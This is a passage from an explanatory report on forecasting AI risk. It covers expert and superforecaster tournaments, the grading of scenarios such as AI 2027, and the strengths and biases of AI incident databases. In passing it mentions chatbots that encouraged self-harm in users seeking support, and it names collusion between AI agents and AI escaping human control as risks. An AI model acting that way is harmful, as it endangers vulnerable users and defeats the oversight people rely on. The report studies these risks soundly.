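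A risk model can also omit an important pathway, so a low estimate of total risk is poor evidence that a system is safe. Murray and colleagues described 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and chose mostly familiar ones for their nine models. Within each model, they set the chance of any unlisted pathway to zero for simplicity. Some workshop participants therefore thought that many current models give only a lower bound on the total risk. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included pathways are not too high.

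Adding detail doesn't necessarily help. Workshop participants warned that a complex model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in weak assumptions may change the result a lot. They favoured comparing several models, which might give different estimates of the total damage but show the same defence working best. In the ransomware example, the expected loss could be $8 million or $512 million, but better backups would cut it by 80% either way.

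## How accurate expert forecasts and scenarios have been

All these methods rely on people's judgement, so it matters how well people have judged AI in the past. They might be good at predicting what AI will be able to do, how much harm it will cause, or which of its risks will be worst, but skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, someone who predicted in 2020 that AI would soon clone voices convincingly might still have misjudged how much money criminals would steal that way, or whether cloned voices would do more damage than fake emails.

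Most of the evidence is about forecasts of AI capabilities, because new test scores appear constantly and anyone can compare them with the predictions. Few forecasts of harm have reached their target dates, and hardly anyone has checked a ranking of risks against later events.

### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far is the tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute paid bonuses to people who argued persuasively and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

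The median estimates for AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

Of the threats considered, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which may have added to the self-selection among the experts.

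### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, and climate technology. AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

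| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so the forecasting errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

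Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism as well as knowledge of AI.

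Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's third percentile. So the participants' knowledge or practice did help.

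Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than five out of six. Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

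The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both favour a formula that predicts no sudden change. A formula also can't forecast an event with no history, such as an AI system escaping human control. But when a trend does exist, a panel should have a good reason to depart from it.

The Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. This could mean that short-run and long-run forecasting skill are unrelated, or that 38 questions are too few to detect a weak relationship. Either way, nobody can use these results to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction risk.

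Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### How LEAP's first forecasts turned out

LEAP, the Institute's continuing panel, asked about newer tests, including FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Many of these problems take expert mathematicians hours or days. When LEAP asked in 2025, the best score in the background material was 19%. The median expert expected the best AI to reach 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

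AI reached 40% at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The experts had forecast a gain of 12 points from the 19% baseline, and the actual gain was 21 points, a fairly modest miss. Murphy and colleagues also asked for a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and the median expert's range of 23% to 41% included the result.

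The later forecasts look much worse. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, just above 93%, the top of the median expert's range for the end of 2030. Simple extrapolation would also have been too low, since another gain of 21 points in the first eight or nine months of 2026 would have given 61%.

Part of the jump may come from a change in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board. LEAP's question refers to the version from April 2025, so its organisers plan to have AI systems tested on the old problems or, if that isn't possible, to ask independent experts. The official answer for 2027 could be well below 94%, since correct solutions to flawed problems can be marked wrong.

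The panel also underestimated AI on hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The exact percentage means little, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.

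Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI progress. In a separate survey about 2025, participants predicted that AI would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of the year, but the best system scored 81%.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the fine print

LEAP also asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, and by mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

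On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library endorsed it the next day.

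Even so, the answer to LEAP's question for 2027 may be "no". The organisers will count a solution only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that one has been found and a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute is slow to recognise solutions because its prize rules require a proof to appear in a suitable publication, at least two years to pass, and the proof to be generally accepted by mathematicians. It published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute regards the proof as historic but holds that a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

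The prize therefore cannot be awarded before late 2028. LEAP's question requires only a report of a solution, not the award, so its organisers may have to decide whether an earlier statement is enough. If they answer "no" for 2027, the median expert's 10% forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis 13 months before the deadline.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2% was a sensible forecast of the official result, but a government that read it as the chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2027 would have been badly misled.

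The panel's written reasons are better evidence of what the experts believed. Some experts gave low forecasts because of the waiting period, but others did so because they doubted AI's abilities. One mathematician wrote that current systems did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all, which was wrong regardless of how the organisers resolve the question.

Forecasts of similar events can differ just because the questions are worded differently. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem solved would be solved by AI. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify under that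 wording because of Alpöge's guidance.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared many forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic about its pace. Todd suggests that a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

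The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

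The panel also underestimated commercial growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. AI's abilities have surprised forecasters much more than its economic effects have.

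Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought of gains in test scores as percentage points, which understates how quickly a low score can climb. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and another advance of the same size might take a score from 10% to 20% rather than to 12%.

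Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some were informal remarks. He had also argued in early 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so the results favour his side of the debate, although he is open about his own misses. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression. By September 2026 it had settled five high-profile predictions, and only the one about a mathematics Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site deliberately looks for the loudest claims. Still, they show that famous people who predict dramatic changes have often been too early, so "everyone underestimated AI" is a poor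 rule.

### Forecasts of harm

Nobody has published comparable scores for forecasts of AI harm. Scores on the tournament's questions about biological and nuclear weapons can't substitute for them, because forecasters can score well on rare events just by giving low probabilities.

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2026 ($25 billion with slow AI progress, $31 billion with rapid progress) will be an early test of the panel's accuracy. Losses grew by about 26% in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring them to about $26 billion. The panel will have shown skill only if its forecast is more accurate than this extrapolation, and one year's result won't be enough to establish that.

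Warnings can also change what happens. If a bank reads that voice cloning will cause huge losses and stops approving transfers by telephone, the losses may never occur. The forecast then looks wrong even though it was useful. Conditional forecasts reduce this problem because an expert can estimate the losses with and without the bank's new rule.

### A ranking of crimes that got the top risk right

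*AI-enabled future crime*, published in 2020 by Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, ranked 20 ways criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. At a two-day workshop, 31 people from universities, government and business compared the crimes by their harm to victims, the criminals' gain, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop. Audio and video impersonation came first.

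That was a good choice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which AI imitated the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The FBI's fraud figures for 2025 also support that choice.

The rest of the ranking has a mixed record. The group of most worrying crimes also included AI-written phishing emails and fake news, both now common, but it included terrorists using driverless cars as weapons, and there has been no wave of such attacks. Cyberattacks that use machine learning were only in the middle group, although the United Nations panel now lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among AI's documented harms. The list had no separate heading for AI-generated sexual images of real people, which have become one of the most widespread abuses.

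Getting the top risk right says little about the quality of the other 19 places. Researchers can compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n risks and a difference of d places for each one, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose experts rank five crimes, and the true order turns out like this:

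| Crime | Experts' rank | True rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0

The experts got the top crime right, but the ranking as a whole was no more accurate than a random order. Nobody can do this calculation for the 2020 list, because no source measures all 20 crimes on the same scale. The fraud figures also don't measure some of what the workshop ranked, such as how hard each crime is to stop.

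Impersonation was easier to predict than it may now seem, because the experts were partly describing a crime that already existed. In 2019, criminals used what was reported to be an AI-cloned voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company. People also remember this ranking because its first choice came true. If twenty groups had each ranked a different crime first, one of them would seem to have predicted correctly, even if only by chance.

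A single miss proves little about forecasting skill. In January 2020, weeks before COVID-19 became a pandemic, the World Economic Forum published a survey of global risks for the next ten years. Infectious diseases came tenth by impact and were not among the ten most likely risks. The pandemic doesn't prove the likelihood ranking wrong, because it may have been unlikely and still happened. To tell skill from luck, researchers would need many rankings published in advance, with an agreed measure of each harm and a date for checking it.

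### Scenarios with dates

Most planning scenarios are not meant as predictions, so nobody can score their accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has written two that are meant as predictions. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year until 2026. In April 2025, he and colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, about a race between a fictional US company and its Chinese rival.

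Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judged the technical claims in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* impressively accurate. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He expected AI revenue by 2023 to be enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. His estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was also close.

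His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. He expected a great surge in AI propaganda, but now says it was smaller than he feared. He also expected AI to shift people's political views and the internet to split into separate ideological worlds, such as one for Christian groups. These forecasts are a small sample from one author, but they show that someone can foresee an AI ability years ahead and still overestimate the harm it will do.

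The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it had predicted. For example, in the scenario, a leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Newer data had raised this estimate to about 75% by July 2026. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than predicted, but OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions, rather than the categories they belong to, also raised the original estimate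 from 65% to 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo had to use their own judgement to decide whether vague ones had come true.

The consultant Johannes Haus found a similar pace in an outside check. He split *AI 2027* into 66 testable claims and until recently estimated that real progress was running at about 70% of the scenario's pace, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). *MIT Technology Review* judged the scenario largely correct on revenue, data centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, but much weaker on social, economic and regulatory effects. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

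In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if those figures are right, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts gave such an acceleration by November a chance of under 4%. A good forecaster can be this surprised once, but the miss suggests that their ranges were too narrow.

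Their dates have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the end of 2025 and April 2026. By November the whole team expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Forecasters are right to change their minds when evidence arrives, but a planner who relied on any one of these dates would have had to start again within months.

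Technical progress is easier to forecast partly because computing power, revenue and test scores often follow fairly smooth trends. Forecasters have no such trends to use when predicting whether two presidents will negotiate or how voters will react to an accident. Nardo argues that AI's future now depends increasingly on such questions, so a good record of forecasting technology will matter less. Risk forecasts face the same difficulty, because whether a dangerous ability leads to a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond.

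### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They begin their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by examining how a forecaster could justify such a number.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from a large asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no way to tell whether anyone is good at making these forecasts, because a forecaster can do well on ordinary questions while overestimating the probability of rare disasters many times over. They add that governments need to justify costly restrictions with reasons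 that people who don't share the forecaster's intuitions can accept.

They still favour government action on AI risk, through policies that make sense whatever the chance of extinction, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They also accept some kinds of forecasting. Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's first paper, whose questions are mainly about events that people can check within a few years.

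One reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities. A government that refuses to restrict a dangerous technology because the risk is uncertain is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. Stating a number at least lets others challenge it. Scott Alexander argued earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that a probability is a more precise way to say "unlikely" and can be meaningful even without a formal model. This is a good defence of using numbers in a discussion, but it doesn't show that a particular number is accurate enough to justify an expensive law.

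Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two. They would use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without waiting for agreed probabilities. They also suggest timing each policy by the relevant evidence. For example, governments could tighten security as AI's abilities grow, but wait for changes in the labour market before expanding support for workers.

The resolved forecasts support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Participants who did well on near-term questions did not agree with one another about long-term risk. People who gave AI a high probability of disaster also tended to give high probabilities to nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that a general sense of danger affects the numbers. (A shared belief, such as that governments handle emergencies badly, could also explain it.)

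But the same results are a reason not to dismiss expert judgement altogether. The tournament's participants were much more accurate than the public, and their median forecast was more accurate still. These results don't test estimates of extinction risk, so they can't support the 3% or the 0.38%, but they do suggest that panels are worth consulting about earlier steps towards a disaster, such as when AI will gain a dangerous ability.

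LEAP's answers suggest that experts have underestimated AI risk by less than they have underestimated AI's abilities. Going by its median estimates for 2050, an expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 5%. The failed predictions about propaganda are a reason to be cautious about raising risk estimates, although an error about propaganda may have little bearing on forecasts about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

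As with scenarios, a rough probability is enough for some decisions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Both estimates support a precaution that is worth taking if the chance is above 0.1%. If a stricter measure is worth taking only above 1%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and no forecast that has resolved so far can show which estimate is more accurate.

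## Incident records and how foresight is combined with them

There is no full record of the harm AI causes, which makes forecasts of that harm harder to make and to score. Several public databases collect incidents reported in the news. They show what kinds of harm AI has caused much better than how often they occur, so a panel can use them more safely as a source of examples than of rates.

### How the main records work

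The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted AI developers to have the kind of shared record of failures that airlines have. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to one already on file. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

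The editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important role. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not investigate, so the database is a record of public allegations. They file a danger that has not yet led to any event as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the definition of an incident as "eventy". Most of the risks that foresight panels study have not yet led to an event, so they fall outside the incident count.

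An incident usually doesn't count as "near harm" if a built-in safeguard worked as designed, such as when a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down. It does count if a scammer with a cloned voice has persuaded someone to transfer money and a bank employee steps in. This rule excludes trivial events, but also cases that would show how often a single safeguard is all that prevents an accident. In an early sample of 100 incidents, coders for the AI Incident Database found 41 cases of harm and 15 near misses, and could not tell in the other 44.

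The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, which yield about 1,000 events involving AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the articles about each event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD gives two figures for the number of events that remain each day, about 10 and about 30, without explaining the difference.

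The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause, severity, legal risk level and type of risk. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, puts the number of incidents in the database at about 1,600. Because the tracker adds no incidents of its own, a trend that appears in both it and the database counts as only one piece of evidence.

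The classifications are uncertain even when people make them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for severity on ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. After the team rewrote its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes, but this test used the same ten incidents the team had used to improve the instructions.

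### What the records miss

Reporters prefer sudden, dramatic events at companies their readers have heard of. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The databases also tend to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines records of 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which contains a child's own account, and points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

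These biases change over time, which makes it harder to tell whether harm is rising than it would be with a steady undercount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI first increases reporting, and that individual incidents then get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Press attention can also move in the opposite direction from harm. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while the accidents became rarer.

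News articles also rarely explain what went wrong inside an AI system. To fill this gap, the database's editors began tagging public responses from the developers and operators involved. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new incidents since the tagging began had such a response. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the fear of lawsuits, since a victim's lawyers can also use a frank account of a failure. Without these accounts, risk modellers lack the information they need most, such as which step failed and what nearly stopped the failure.

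How easily researchers can find incidents that harmed workers depends on a record's categories. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two trackers in August 2024. The OECD monitor listed 600 US incidents affecting workers since January 2023. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and kept 57. Matching a search word was a poor guide to whether an incident concerned harm to workers. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" did, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, partly because that word also appears in stories about payments to consumers.

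The totals of 600 and 57 are not comparable, because the first comes from automatic labels covering 19 months in one country, while the second comes from one researcher's judgement of the database's whole history. The OECD's label also covers both people whom AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build it. The OECD marked 35% of the worker incidents as future threats, and 70% of those in arts and entertainment. Ledford suspects that entertainment is overrepresented because the Hollywood strikes over AI produced so many news articles. A labour ministry that ranked industries by these counts might therefore focus on actors and overlook warehouse staff.

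### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

A count of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts must separate these three factors. For example, if use doubles, harm per use halves and reporters cover three times as many cases, the count triples even though the amount of harm has not changed.

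One recorded incident can also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that these incidents covered two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase presumably comes from three records that each summarise many cases.

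Self-driving cars allow a rare check on the AI Incident Database. California requires companies that test them to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and to report each year how far the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the database. It used six phases, an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics, running from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". For each of the two sources, it assigned every month to a phase according to how high the count was and whether it was rising.

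The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months. Some matches would occur by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected if each record kept its own mix of phases but assigned them to months at random. Here that expected agreement was 9.7%:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

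A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. (Abraham and colleagues date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

Much of the mismatch comes from months in which the AI Incident Database had no self-driving incidents. There were 46 such months out of 85, and the DMV recorded at least one collision in each of them. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

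The test is somewhat harsh because the records cover different events. The DMV counts minor collisions in California, while the database overrepresents newsworthy crashes and includes some from elsewhere. The database could be a fair record of serious crashes and still differ from the DMV's list, which is mostly minor collisions. But the result shows that analysts can't substitute the database for a mandatory count.

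Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves. They picked out the first incident involving Waymo's cars in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They argue that they found important shifts this way that the statistical method had missed. That is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history and had the official data. A proper test would give the reports to an independent panel and score its answers.

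Mileage data make it possible to calculate an incident rate, which a news archive alone cannot provide. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). For most AI products, outsiders have no comparable measure of use.

Careless readings of the database can spread quickly. In 2026 its blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline citing a "study" that found such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale.

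### What an empty record shows

Even a perfect record would say little about catastrophes that have never happened. By the calculation given earlier, four quiet years rule out only yearly probabilities above 53% at the 95% level. After a fifth, the limit becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A yearly chance of 45% would still be compatible with the record. For longer quiet periods, the highest compatible yearly chance is roughly three divided by the number of years, which gives about 10% after 30 years and 3% after a century. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% would take about 300 quiet years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

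The 45% is only an upper limit. To get an estimate, a forecaster has to start with an opinion and adjust it to the evidence. Suppose she starts at 1% a year and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen one catastrophe in 100 comparable years. After five years without a catastrophe, her estimate falls to one in 105, or 0.95%. Another forecaster starts by treating every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the same five years, his estimate for the next year is one in seven, or 14%. Their estimates differ only because they started with different opinions.

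Counting AI systems instead of years doesn't solve the problem. A million copies of a model running for a year aren't a million independent trials, because they share the same flaws and could all fail together.

An empty record can also mean that nobody noticed an incident. Abraham and colleagues describe their first phase as "absence of evidence", which fits the 46 months with no recorded incident. People would notice a million deaths but might miss AI's part in them. For example, if an engineered disease spread, investigators might never learn that its maker had used a chatbot.

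### Projecting the count to 2030

In January 2026, a team that began its work at a forecasting hackathon projected that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. This is equivalent to growth of about 43% to 62% a year over five years.

The team used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. They let the pace change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. A second model divided the total among the risk domains in MIT's repository. The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range. When they tested the method on 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data, it did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when the count surged, but it didn't beat that average every time.

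The team forecast how many incidents would be recorded. They noted that one person had compiled half of the reports, so the count could drop if that person stopped, even while harm was rising. They also assumed that growth would continue without new laws or a slowdown in AI's spread.

A more serious limit for foresight is that the projection can only extend known categories. The second model uses past trends to assign every future incident to an existing domain. A new kind of harm has no past trend, and a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the totals the model uses. The projection also counts each incident once, whether it involves a single fake video or a million deaths. It could help a regulator decide how many people to hire to read incident reports, but not which risk deserves the most attention.

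### What incidents offer panels

Panels can use past incidents as a starting point when the data are good enough, as with reported losses from cybercrime. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT and Queensland Delphi study, reports that participants disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, such as misaligned AI and the centralisation of power, than about some risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

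Researchers can also use recorded harm to correct a panel's severity scale. The Delphi researchers adapted their five severity levels from work on classifying AI harm, including a framework from CSET. They raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because the estimated damage from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. With the old threshold, experts could have given those risks a probability near 100% just by expecting current losses to continue. The change left a gap in the scale between the two figures. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* shows a version that closes it by counting losses in that range as severe.

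The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also rates incidents from 1 to 5 on a scale based on CSET's work. Researchers could therefore compare the severity that experts predicted with the severity of the incidents that followed, but the low agreement between the two reviewers suggests that each incident would need several raters.

Incidents can also alert a panel to risks it had not considered. Biases in news coverage matter much less for this purpose, because one well-documented case is enough to put a risk on the list, though not to estimate its frequency. Changes in the mix of incidents can also prompt a panel to review its list. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. A panel still using a list from 2021 should at least check whether it covers these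 systems properly.

### What panels offer the people who keep records

Expert panels can tell the people who keep incident records what to look for. The AI Incident Database had no category for workers, so Ledford had to build one by hand. If a panel identifies collusion between AI agents as a serious risk, editors can add a category for it before the first clear case arrives, so that early cases aren't scattered among "fraud", "software failure" and "other".

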